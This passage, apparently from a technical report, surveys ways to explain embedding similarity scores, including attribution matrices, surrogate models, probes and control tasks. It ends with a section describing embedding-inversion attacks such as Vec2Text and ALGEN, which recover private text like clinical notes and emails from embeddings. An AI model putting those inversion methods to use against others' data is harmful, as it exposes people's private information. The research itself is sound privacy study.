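On a standard similarity benchmark, the cosines of Möller and colleagues' best adjusted model had a rank correlation of 85.9 (times 100) with human ratings, compared with 87.6 for the same model without the adjustment. They describe the loss of 1.7 points as modest. But the matrix adds up to the dot product, not the cosine, and the adjusted model's dot products reached only 82.6. So the score that the method explains exactly is 5 points worse than the unadjusted model's cosine. Dot products are also harder to compare, because a text's dot product with itself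 need not be 1.

*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, a 2024 follow-up by the same researchers, leaves the model unchanged, but its matrix only approximates the score. According to Opitz and colleagues, the approximate values correlate well enough with the exact ones to be useful. A law firm with a search system in use would have to retrain its model and test the rankings again to get exact explanations. The approximate version explains the model the firm already uses, but doesn't guarantee that the parts add up to the score.

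### Passing the score backwards

BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues developed for images, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pairs of inputs. LRP starts with a number that the network computed and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. If a neuron has the value 2 because its inputs contributed 3 and −1, the simplest rule gives those inputs shares of 3 and −1. LRP then divides each share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens.

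BiLRP does this separately for every coordinate of the embedding. It then multiplies the two texts' shares and adds up the products:

R(s, t) = Σₖ Rₖ(s) R′ₖ(t).

In the kitten example, the first coordinate assigns 2 to "kitten" and 1 to "cat", and the second assigns 1 to "sleeps" and −1 to "wakes". The exact matrix therefore has two nonzero entries: 2 for "kitten" and "cat", and −1 for "sleeps" and "wakes".

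BiLRP's formula has the same form as the one for integrated Jacobians, but the methods compute the contributions differently. Integrated Jacobians work with any differentiable encoder, but they depend on the choice of reference and on how the encoder behaves on the line between padding and text, where the token vectors are blends that no real text produces. BiLRP runs the encoder only on the actual text, but it needs a suitable rule for every type of layer.

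Eberle and colleagues prove that the entries of BiLRP's matrix add up to the score for networks that replace negative values with zero and have no biases, which are constants added inside a layer. Transformers don't meet these conditions. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) therefore treat two quantities as constants in the backward pass: the attention weights, which determine how much each token's vector draws on the others, and the divisor that rescales each vector. The entries then add up to much closer to the score than they do with ordinary derivatives, though the biases still leave a gap.

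Because BiLRP holds the attention weights constant, it gives a word no credit for any influence it has by changing how much attention other words receive. If the 2 for "very" acted as an attention weight on "late", BiLRP would assign the whole embedding of 6 to "late" and nothing to "very". In a real transformer, "very" would probably get some credit through its own vector.

### The same sum can have several divisions

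The reference also affects the result. In the small encoder, a modifier with the value 1 leaves the next word unchanged, so (1, 0) is arguably a more neutral reference than (0, 0). Its embedding is also zero, so no extra terms remain, but the contributions are different:

| Method | very | late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
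| BiLRP, with "very" as an attention weight | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three totals in the table are correct, so a correct total can't show which division of the score to prefer. Möller and colleagues nonetheless conclude from their matching total that their attributions are provably correct and faithful. Checking the total is still useful, because a wrong one would indicate missing terms or too few steps along the line. In their February 2025 survey, Opitz and colleagues advise against treating any attribution as the one true explanation and cite mathematical results that limit what attribution methods can establish.

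BiLRP's original version has a setting, γ, that also changes the division without changing the total, by giving extra weight to positive contributions. For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, setting γ to 1 doubles the 3 before the division, so the inputs get 2.4 and −0.4, which still add up to 2.

Choosing between ways of dividing a score among pairs requires a case where the correct division is known. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, and it did so almost perfectly. The correct explanation therefore assigns the score to the matching digits. With γ at zero, the matrix also contained negative values that had no basis in the task. A small positive γ removed most of them and brought the matrix closer to the correct one, but larger values made it worse.

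Vasileiou and Eberle built a similar test for text. They trained a BERT model to predict how many noun matches two sentences contained and compared each explanation with a matrix of the matching nouns. The average cosine similarity to the correct matrix was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for dot products between token vectors, and 0.62 for a method based on ordinary second derivatives. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact figures because the model's counts on new sentences had a mean squared error of 0.87, so they were typically off by almost one match. Some of the disagreement may come from the model using the wrong words, not from BiLRP misreporting them.

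In a second test, on ordinary similarity models, Vasileiou and Eberle added a sentence's tokens back one at a time, starting with those BiLRP rated most relevant, and measured how quickly the embedding approached that of the full sentence. The embedding approached it faster with BiLRP's order than with the other methods' orders. To rank the tokens, they added up each token's values over all the tokens in the other sentence, so the test is stronger evidence that BiLRP identifies important words than that it identifies important pairs.

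### What the matrices show about layers

Researchers can attribute a score to the words as they enter the encoder or to the token vectors at any later layer, and the result depends heavily on this choice. In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, the word "poorly" reverses the sense of a sentence. It lowers the score in the matrices for layers 7 and 11 but has no such effect in the matrix for the encoder's final output.

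The same difference appeared across 1,000 sentence pairs. At layer 11, 38 percent of the values were negative, while at the output 95 percent were positive. A display based only on the final token vectors could therefore hide most of the evidence against a match. In another example, the matrix for layer 9 correctly relates "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. This is only one case, and testing negation requires many controlled pairs.

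The matrices are also hard to shorten. The strongest 5 percent of token pairs added up to 77 percent of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many sentences the total from these pairs was far above or below the real score. Reducing the deviation to less than 5 points required at least 78 percent of the pairs. Two sentences of ten tokens each have 100 pairs, so a reader would need about 78 of them for a reliable account.

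### Nouns, exact words and markers

Both methods give nouns and verbs a large role. Vasileiou and Eberle added up BiLRP's values by part of speech for 1,379 sentence pairs. In a Sentence-BERT model, the largest positive totals came from nouns paired with other nouns, with verbs, and with the marker that separates sentences. Parts of speech that occur often tend to have larger totals, so these results don't show that a typical noun matters more than a typical adjective.

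In BERT with average pooling and no similarity training, pairs of separator markers contributed the largest total. Every sentence has such a marker, so these pairs reveal little about what two sentences have in common. Their contribution was much smaller in the Sentence-BERT model.

Models without similarity training also relied heavily on matches between identical tokens, which made their scores less accurate when the two sentences were in different languages. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 47.3 to 58.5 for sentence pairs in a single language, but a multilingual BERT model reached only 24.8 to 35.5 for pairs in different languages. A possible reason is that, in BiLRP's matrices for English and German, matches between nouns and between verbs contributed less in English-German pairs than in English pairs. In one example, the English sentences matched mainly on "eating", while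 their German translations matched more on the article "eine".

On a set of 100 biomedical sentence pairs, BERT and Sentence-BERT also relied on repeated words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". This works for similar sentences, but all the tested models were less accurate on dissimilar pairs, which may share vocabulary. Vasileiou and Eberle think a third model, SGPT, was better at matching specialist terms, because its strongest pairs included the names of gene-regulating molecules. The evidence is weak, because those names were paired with words like "reports" and "human", and SGPT's correlation with the experts' ratings was only 2.9 points higher than Sentence-BERT's.

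Attribution can be most useful when it reveals an unintended reason for a score. Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to compare scanned astronomical tables from historical textbooks. A general image network based its score partly on the tables' borders, while a network designed for the task matched pairs of digits. One pair of tables was enough to expose the problem, but measuring how often it occurs would take many more.

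### What the stop-word study measured

The XPLAINSIM toolkit of Opitz and colleagues applies approximate integrated Jacobians to newer search and multilingual models. With this method, they added up each passage word's values over the whole query and found that stop words contribute almost nothing to a search model's scores.

The study concludes that the model has learned to ignore stop words. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A word's total can also be near zero because a positive value for one query word cancels a negative value for another. Many content words had totals near zero too. And since the study used only correct passages, it doesn't show whether stop words help the model reject wrong ones.

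The list of stop words also matters. Opitz and colleagues used the list from NLTK, a common language-processing library, and that list includes "not" and "no". If the model treats these words like "the" and "of", behavior that looks efficient would be a serious fault in legal search.

### From a matrix to a word alignment

Opitz and colleagues found the raw matrices too flat to interpret easily, so XPLAINSIM can reduce them to yes-or-no links between words. One procedure, MaxAlign, links two words only if each has its highest value with the other. For example, if "dog" and "the" both have their highest value with the German word "Hund", but "Hund" has its highest with "dog", only "dog" and "Hund" are linked.

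The other procedure, FlowAlign, uses optimal transport, as Word Mover's Distance does. It treats high attributions as low transport costs and keeps every link whose weight in the optimal plan exceeds a small threshold, so a word can have several links.

The researchers tested the links against human word alignments between English and ten other European languages. The human alignments are yes-or-no links, so the study gives no score for the matrices before sparsification. The table compares the two procedures, with all figures multiplied by 100. Precision is the share of the procedure's links that people also made, and recall is the share of the human links that the procedure found.

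| Model | MaxAlign precision | MaxAlign recall | MaxAlign F1 | FlowAlign precision | FlowAlign recall | FlowAlign F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 52.7 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 79.7 | 33.4 | 47.1 | 63.6 | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 79.9 | 37.1 | 50.7 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Multilingual E5 | 77.5 | 47.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| Multilingual GTE | 77.9 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 63.7 |

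Linking words by position alone gives an F1 score of 25.3, so the attributions contain information about translation. Multilingual MPNet and E5 started as XLM-R, a general language model, and were then trained to compare whole texts. Their higher scores suggest that this training also taught them which words correspond, without any labelled word pairs.

Some of FlowAlign's advantage comes from the procedure itself. Transport has to move every word's weight somewhere, which produces more links even when the matrix is vague. The researchers also used human alignments to tune the minimum weight for a link. For XLM-R, FlowAlign raised recall from 6.4 to 47.0 with almost no change in precision. For the other models, it found more links, but a smaller share of them was correct. Someone who wants a few reliable links would do better with MaxAlign.

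Either way, the links no longer add up to the similarity score, and they can't show that a pair of words lowered it. In the kitten example, the −1 for "sleeps" and "wakes" would become either a link or a blank.

### Thousands of backward passes

Both methods need one backward pass through the encoder for every coordinate of each text's embedding, so a pair of texts with 768-coordinate embeddings requires 1,536 passes. Vasileiou and Eberle report that BiLRP took about two minutes per sentence pair on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. Newer hardware is faster, but newer embeddings are often longer, and a pair with 4,096 coordinates per embedding would require 8,192 passes. Integrated Jacobians multiply the number of passes by the number of steps between the reference and the text. At 50 steps and 768 coordinates, a pair of texts needs 76,800 passes, though many can run in parallel.

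A system can reuse part of this work, because a text's contributions don't depend on the text it is compared with. To explain ten search results for one query, the system has to process 11 texts instead of 20. It could also store the contributions for each document, but a passage of 200 tokens would need 200 numbers for every number in its embedding.

Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation for images by adding a random projection that shortened the vectors to 100 coordinates. Such a projection roughly preserves dot products, so the explanation describes a score close to the original. Opitz and colleagues also warn that the method can use a lot of memory. For 200 tokens with 768 numbers each, the full table of derivatives has about 118 million entries. A program can avoid storing it by adding up the contributions within each token after every pass, which leaves 153,600 numbers. Even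 so, Opitz and colleagues consider the method impractical for long texts without further changes.

The computation required also affects which explanation a user gets. In Möller and colleagues' MPNet model, the attributions for layer 9 summed to within about 0.005 of the score after 50 steps. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to come within 0.002, and the earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. In a RoBERTa model of the same depth, even attributions to the input came within about 0.01 of the score by then. The matrix that is practical to compute for MPNet therefore divides the score among vectors that nine layers have mixed with their context. A lawyer who sees a high value for "appeal" at that layer can't tell whether it comes from the word itself or from a "dismissed" beside it.

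## Can a simpler model stand in for the embedding model?

A law firm that buys its embeddings through an online interface can't compute the encoder's gradients, but it can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the encoder's scores. A local surrogate estimates how the score for one pair of texts changes when some of their words are removed. A global surrogate predicts the scores of many pairs with a single formula, based for instance on the number of words each pair shares.

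### Deleting words and fitting a formula

To build a local surrogate for a similarity score, a program applies ELI5's method for a single text to both texts. It makes many copies of the pair, deletes or masks random words in each, and fits a formula that predicts each copy's score from the remaining words.

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, approximates a model that takes a single input with a simpler formula. The formula has a constant and one weight per word. LIME fits it to the model's outputs on altered copies of the text, and copies closer to the original count more in the fit.

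One weight per word isn't enough to predict similarity. Suppose one sentence contains "kitten" and the other "cat", and the program keeps or removes each of these two words while leaving all the others in place. The table shows invented scores for the four possible combinations, with the predictions of the best formula that has no term for the pair.

| "kitten" | "cat" | Actual score | Prediction without a pair term |
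|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Present | Missing | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Missing | Present | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Missing | Missing | 0.20 | 0.11 |

"Kitten" adds 0.10 to the score when "cat" is missing and 0.45 when "cat" is present. A single weight can't be both, so the best formula uses 0.275, which is halfway between them, and misses all four scores by about 0.09. A term for the pair removes the error. Its value is the interaction:

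0.80 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.35.

The full score of 0.80 is then the sum of 0.20 for the remaining words, 0.10 for "kitten", 0.15 for "cat" and an additional 0.35 for the two together. More than half of the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 depends on both words being present.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

In longer texts, a word's effect also depends on which other words remain, so a method has to average over many combinations. Game theory offers several ways to do this, which were developed to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the words and the earnings are the score.

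A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is put back, taken over every order in which the words can be put back. Its Banzhaf value is the average change over every set of other words, with each set counted equally. With only two words, the methods agree: "kitten" gets 0.275 and "cat" gets 0.325. These are also the weights in the formula without a pair term. They add up to the whole rise of 0.60, but each includes half of the interaction, so a reader can't see that this part of the rise required both words.

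The two values differ once there are more words. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 only if three particular words are all present. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because it changes the score in only one of the four possible combinations of the other two. Shapley values always add up to the whole change, but Banzhaf values may not.

However, Shapley values give more weight to nearly empty texts than Banzhaf values do. In an eleven-word text, the case where all ten other words are missing has a weight of 1/11 in a word's Shapley value but only 1/1,024 in its Banzhaf value. An encoder's score for a nearly empty text may be a poor guide to how it handles a complete one.

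Both approaches extend to pairs of words by averaging the interaction over different sets of remaining words. They are closely related to LIME. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, fits the same kind of weighted formula as LIME but bases the weights on how many words remain.

### FIxLIP: tests on images and captions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, apply these ideas to encoders such as CLIP, which embed an image and a caption separately and compare them by cosine. Their method, FIxLIP, fits the formula

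score ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the caption tokens and image patches present in a copy, and the second over all pairs of them. This includes pairs within the caption and within the image, which the matrices of BiLRP and integrated Jacobians don't list.

The setting p is the probability that each part stays in a copy. At p = 0.5, every combination of parts has equal weight, as in the Banzhaf value. At p = 0.7, a copy of a 20-token caption keeps 14 tokens on average instead of 10, so the copies are closer to real captions.

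FIxLIP compares every masked image with every masked caption, which saves computation because the embeddings can be reused. The experiments used about two million scores for each image-caption pair. Baniecki and colleagues report that this approach made encoding more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

One test used images made of four joined pictures, with captions that named one to four of the objects shown. A good explanation should give the word "banana" positive interactions with the patches that show the banana and negative interactions with patches that show objects missing from the caption. When the caption named all four objects, the share of interaction strength that matched these expectations was 0.81 to 0.86 for FIxLIP and 0.28 to 0.37 for methods that give each part a single importance value. Random values would score 0.25. Part of the gap comes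 from the test's design, because a single value per patch can't link the patch to a particular word.

XCLIP, a gradient-based method for pairs, did even better on this test, with 0.92. But FIxLIP was better at choosing which parts to delete to lower or preserve the score. Baniecki and colleagues think XCLIP did worse there because it covers only pairs with one part from each input. So an explanation can match words with the right objects and still poorly describe how the score changes when parts are missing.

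The researchers measured fidelity, or how closely a surrogate imitates its target, more directly by comparing each explanation's predictions with CLIP's scores on 1,000 masked copies. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for the other methods and higher for FIxLIP. Some advantage is expected, since FIxLIP is the only one of these methods fitted to predict such scores.

Fidelity also depended on how heavily the copies were masked. A formula fitted to lightly masked copies (p = 0.7) did much better on heavily masked ones (p = 0.3) than a formula fitted to heavily masked copies did on lightly masked ones. Heavily masked copies are therefore a poor guide to nearly complete inputs, which are closer to what users compare.

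For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on the 1,000 images and captions with the highest similarity scores, so the experiments don't show how well it explains a low score, such as a missed search result. FIxLIP also performed worse as the number of parts grew. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 possible pairs of parts. For such inputs, the program by default first selects 72 parts with high individual importance and fits interactions only among those. This selection could drop a part that raises the score when paired with one part and lowers it when paired with another, because the two effects cancel out. The word "not" in a legal text might be an example.

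The method should transfer to pairs of texts, because text encoders also embed their inputs separately, but the experiments don't show how well it would work. Deleting words may cause more trouble than hiding image patches. An image with a few blank patches usually still shows the same scene, but "The court did not dismiss the appeal" has the opposite meaning without "not". Long texts also produce too many terms to read, since two passages of 200 tokens each together have 79,800 pairs of tokens.

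Even an incomplete list of interactions can be useful. For one image and caption, FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". The high score apparently came partly from a coincidence of spelling.

### Reproducing a page of search results

A search user may want an explanation of a whole list of results rather than of a single document. Saha and colleagues call this a listwise explanation. A pointwise explanation covers one score, and a pairwise explanation covers why one document ranks above another.

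*Explain like I am BM25* (Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues, 2023) explains a neural search model's list of results by finding an "equivalent query". This is a set of words for which BM25, the word-matching formula, returns the same documents as the neural model did for the user's original query. The surrogate is local because each equivalent query applies to only one original query, but it covers the first ten results together. A reader can then use BM25's formula to see how much each word contributes.

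The program starts with an empty query and repeatedly adds or removes a word, drawing words from the ten documents that the neural model returned. It runs each new query through BM25 and measures how much the results overlap with the neural model's. It then continues from the best query so far, returning to an earlier one if a line of changes stops helping. The search stops after at most ten levels of changes.

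For the query "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the equivalent query for one neural model included "dish", "switzerland" and "vacherin", while the one for another model included "german", "meat" and "appenzel" (BM25 uses shortened word forms). Vacherin and Appenzeller are both Swiss cheeses, but the other words suggest that the models favoured different passages.

The table gives average results for three systems on MS MARCO passages. ANCE uses one vector per text, ColBERT uses late interaction, and MonoT5 processes the query and passage together. "Shared results" is the number of documents in both top-ten lists divided by the number in either. Search quality is measured on the first ten results.

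| System imitated | Shared results, BM25 with original query | Shared results, BM25 with equivalent query | Search quality, neural system | Search quality, BM25 with equivalent query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ColBERT | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MonoT5 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

A value of 0.50 means the lists share about two thirds of their documents, so around three of the ten results remain unexplained. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list produced similar values, from 0.49 to 0.52, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the original query.

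The equivalent queries also find nearly as many relevant passages as the neural systems, and far more than BM25 does with the original query (search quality 0.46). This doesn't make the imitation more exact, because two equally good lists can contain different documents. The equivalent query also can't replace the neural system for a new search, because it benefits from words in passages that the system has already found.

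Llordes and colleagues measured the overlap on the same ten results they had used to choose the words, so it is hard to tell whether a word reflects why the neural model returned those results. "Vacherin" might be in the query because it occurs in few passages and so retrieves one that the model happened to return. A stricter test would add new passages to the collection and check whether the equivalent query still predicts which of them the model ranks highly.

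A low overlap can be equally hard to interpret. A simpler search procedure that never returned to earlier queries reached only about 0.30 on shared results. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the search for words rather than from limits on what BM25 can imitate.

### One formula for many pairs

A global surrogate can be as simple as a regression, which finds the weights that best predict an encoder's scores from a few readable features. For pairs of court decisions, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

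score ≈ 0.25 + 0.40 × share of words in common + 0.20 × share of names in common − 0.05 × difference in negation.

The simpler model predicts a score of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.60 for two decisions that share half their words and all their names but differ in negation. A law firm could see from the small weight for negation that the encoder may give opposite decisions similar scores. An explanation of a single pair could not show that this is a general tendency.

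The weights are hard to interpret when features occur together. Decisions that share names usually share other words too, so a regression may fit almost as well with weight shifted from one feature to the other. Rudin raised a similar objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) reduced this problem by building sentences with controlled vocabulary and grammar, then relating the encoders' cosine similarity scores to those properties. They found that the scores depended especially strongly on whether two sentences named the same participants. In a legal search, two cases about a landlord and a tenant might therefore score highly even if the landlord sued in one and the tenant in the other.

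### What a good fit proves

A surrogate that accurately predicts an encoder's scores may still use different information from the encoder. Suppose that in a firm's collection, one court dismissed every appeal and another allowed every appeal. A formula based on whether two decisions have the same outcome would fit the scores exactly as well as one based on whether they come from the same court. Only a decision that breaks this pattern could show whether the encoder responds to the outcome or the court.

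Saha and colleagues describe a stronger interpretation of word lists like those of Llordes and colleagues, which is that the neural model "must be implicitly detecting matches" with the listed words, as BM25 would. Similar results from the two models don't justify that conclusion. BM25 might find a passage because it contains "vacherin", while the neural model finds the same passage because it answers a question about food.

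Masking gives better evidence about causes because it changes the text itself. If deleting the court's name lowers a score by 0.3, the name affected that score. But the broken grammar of the altered text may also affect its score, especially when many words are missing.

Keeping more words makes the copies more natural but provides less evidence about interactions. Estimating the interaction between "kitten" and "cat" requires some copies in which both are missing. If each word has a 50 percent chance of staying, a quarter of the copies lack both, compared with one in a hundred when the chance is 90 percent.

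High average fidelity can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a formula predicts the scores of 990 pairs of decisions perfectly but is wrong by 0.3 for the ten pairs with opposite outcomes. If the encoder's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula still accounts for 96 percent of their variance. A lawyer who relied on that figure would not know that the formula fails whenever the outcomes differ.

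### Why use an imperfect copy?

Defenders of surrogates can reply that a surrogate's error is at least measurable, because it makes predictions about new inputs that anyone who can run the encoder can check. With an attribution matrix, a correct total doesn't show that the individual attributions are right.

A local surrogate applies to one pair, so a program can check it on new copies of the same two texts. This partly answers Rudin's objection that a user can't know when an explanation with 90 percent accuracy is wrong. Llordes and colleagues measure the overlap for each query and found it relatively high for most queries. They suggest that low values arise because the model's top ten documents don't contain enough suitable words. A search system could use such measurements to withhold an explanation when its surrogate fits badly.

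Because a surrogate needs only a model's outputs, the same procedure can also compare models with different designs. In the test with four named objects, FIxLIP's explanations scored 0.85 for CLIP and 0.89 for SigLIP-2, a newer encoder of similar size. A law firm choosing between two suppliers' encoders could use a surrogate to check how much removing "not" from a decision changes each encoder's scores.

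## What do probes and controlled test sentences reveal?

A surrogate summarises an encoder's scores in one formula. Researchers can also test for a single property, such as whether an encoder registers a sentence's tense. They can train a probe to predict the tense from the embedding, which shows whether the embedding contains that information. Or they can write sentences that differ only in tense and compare their similarity scores, which shows whether tense changes the score.

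### Ten properties of a sentence

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) sets out ten probing tasks. For the tense task, the researchers took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as past or present. An encoder turned 100,000 of these sentences into embeddings. With the encoder fixed, a small neural network, the probe, learned to predict the labels from the embeddings alone. The researchers then tested the probe on 10,000 new sentences. No labelled verb form occurred in both sets, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

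The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three kinds of embedding. The first is an average of fixed word vectors. The other two come from a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. The second uses random weights, and the third uses weights trained on English–French translation.

| What the probe predicts | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Translation network |
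|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence (six ranges) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Its top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
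| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether one word is out of place | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so the probe can't detect swapped words in the average. It still identifies the tense of the main verb 89 percent of the time, even though an average doesn't record which verb is the main one. Conneau and colleagues explain that in 95 percent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs. The probe may therefore be detecting the tense of verbs in general.

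The untrained network did as well as the trained one at identifying tense and detecting misplaced words, so a successful probe doesn't show that an encoder learned the property in training.

Conneau and colleagues also compared probe results with performance on practical tasks for more than 40 embeddings. Embeddings that preserved individual words did better on every practical task, including similarity ratings. Those that preserved sentence length did worse on most of them.

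### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any task from a vector that preserves its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "court", for example, might be number 17 wherever it occurs. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

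They tested probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the network can learn random labels almost as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both the real task and the random labels.

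That explanation also reveals a weakness in the control. Each random label depends on the word's identity, which the vector contains, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this problem arose with a probe that scored 94 percent on parts of speech and 74 percent on random labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test had indicated the opposite. Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as one.

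Control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn random labels, need some adaptation for text embeddings. A word recurs in many sentences, but a whole sentence rarely occurs twice, so memorising the label for one sentence wouldn't help with the next. A researcher could instead assign the random labels to particular words and train the probe to predict the label of whichever of those words a sentence contains.

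### Removing a property

A probe can be selective even if the model doesn't use the property it predicts. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's word vectors. They trained a linear probe to predict the property and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors.

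Deleting any part of a vector can lower accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a comparison. BERT's accuracy was 94 percent before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
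| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer. But removing that information from BERT did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage that removal caused, though six cases are too few to rule out a correlation.

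The researchers conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence is weak. They deleted 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves only 30, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. When they gave the model the correct grammatical relations, its accuracy recovered only to 74 percent, so the deletion had removed other information too. The result for broad parts of speech is much more convincing.

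The same experiment would work for text embeddings, with similarity scores in place of word prediction. A researcher could delete the directions that encode tense from every embedding and check whether the search results change.

### A perfect probe and an unchanged score

Tense might hardly affect similarity rankings even if a probe could predict it perfectly from the embeddings. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is 0.01 for past tense and −0.01 for present tense. A probe can always predict the tense from the sign of that coordinate. In the dot product, the coordinate contributes 0.0001 if two texts have the same tense and −0.0001 if they don't. That difference of 0.0002 is too small to change the order of two documents that would otherwise score 0.80 and 0.79.

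If the coordinate were 0.3 or −0.3 instead, the difference would be 0.18, which could easily reorder the results. The probe would be right every time in both cases because it can give a small coordinate a large weight, while the dot product multiplies the coordinates without reweighting them.

Experiments on small transformers suggest that some properties account for much more of the variation between a model's vectors than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained transformers to report several facts about artificial English sentences. At one late layer, most of the variation came from which nouns filled which roles. Sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) accounted for more of the variation than tense did. These models were not text encoders, but an encoder with similar proportions would give similarity scores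 that depended mainly on nouns.

### Reconstructing the text

An embedding can preserve far more than any list of probing tasks covers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the whole text from its embedding. In their method, Vec2Text, a language model first guesses the text. The encoder then embeds the guess, and a second model rewrites the guess using the difference between its embedding and the original one. The process repeats until the two embeddings nearly match.

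For passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, keeping several candidates at each round, the method recovered 92 percent of the passages word for word from one encoder's embeddings. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 61 percent of passages of about that length but only 8 percent of passages averaging 81 tokens. Clinical notes are a harder test because a language model can't guess a patient's name from the context. The method recovered 89 percent of the full names but reproduced only 26 percent of the notes exactly.

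Vec2Text can also recover text from newer commercial embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied it to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round. Ignoring capitalisation, it recovered 47 percent of health-related instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 32 percent from Mistral's mistral-embed. For general instructions, the figures were 25 and 19 percent. The health-related instructions often used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess.

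Other methods do not need a separate inversion model for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses the same correction model for every encoder and reports recovering sensitive information from more than 80 percent of a set of company emails. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two more methods, ALGEN and Zero2Text. ALGEN uses a few examples to learn a linear map from one encoder's embeddings to another's. Zero2Text uses a language model to propose sentences, then queries the encoder to find those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

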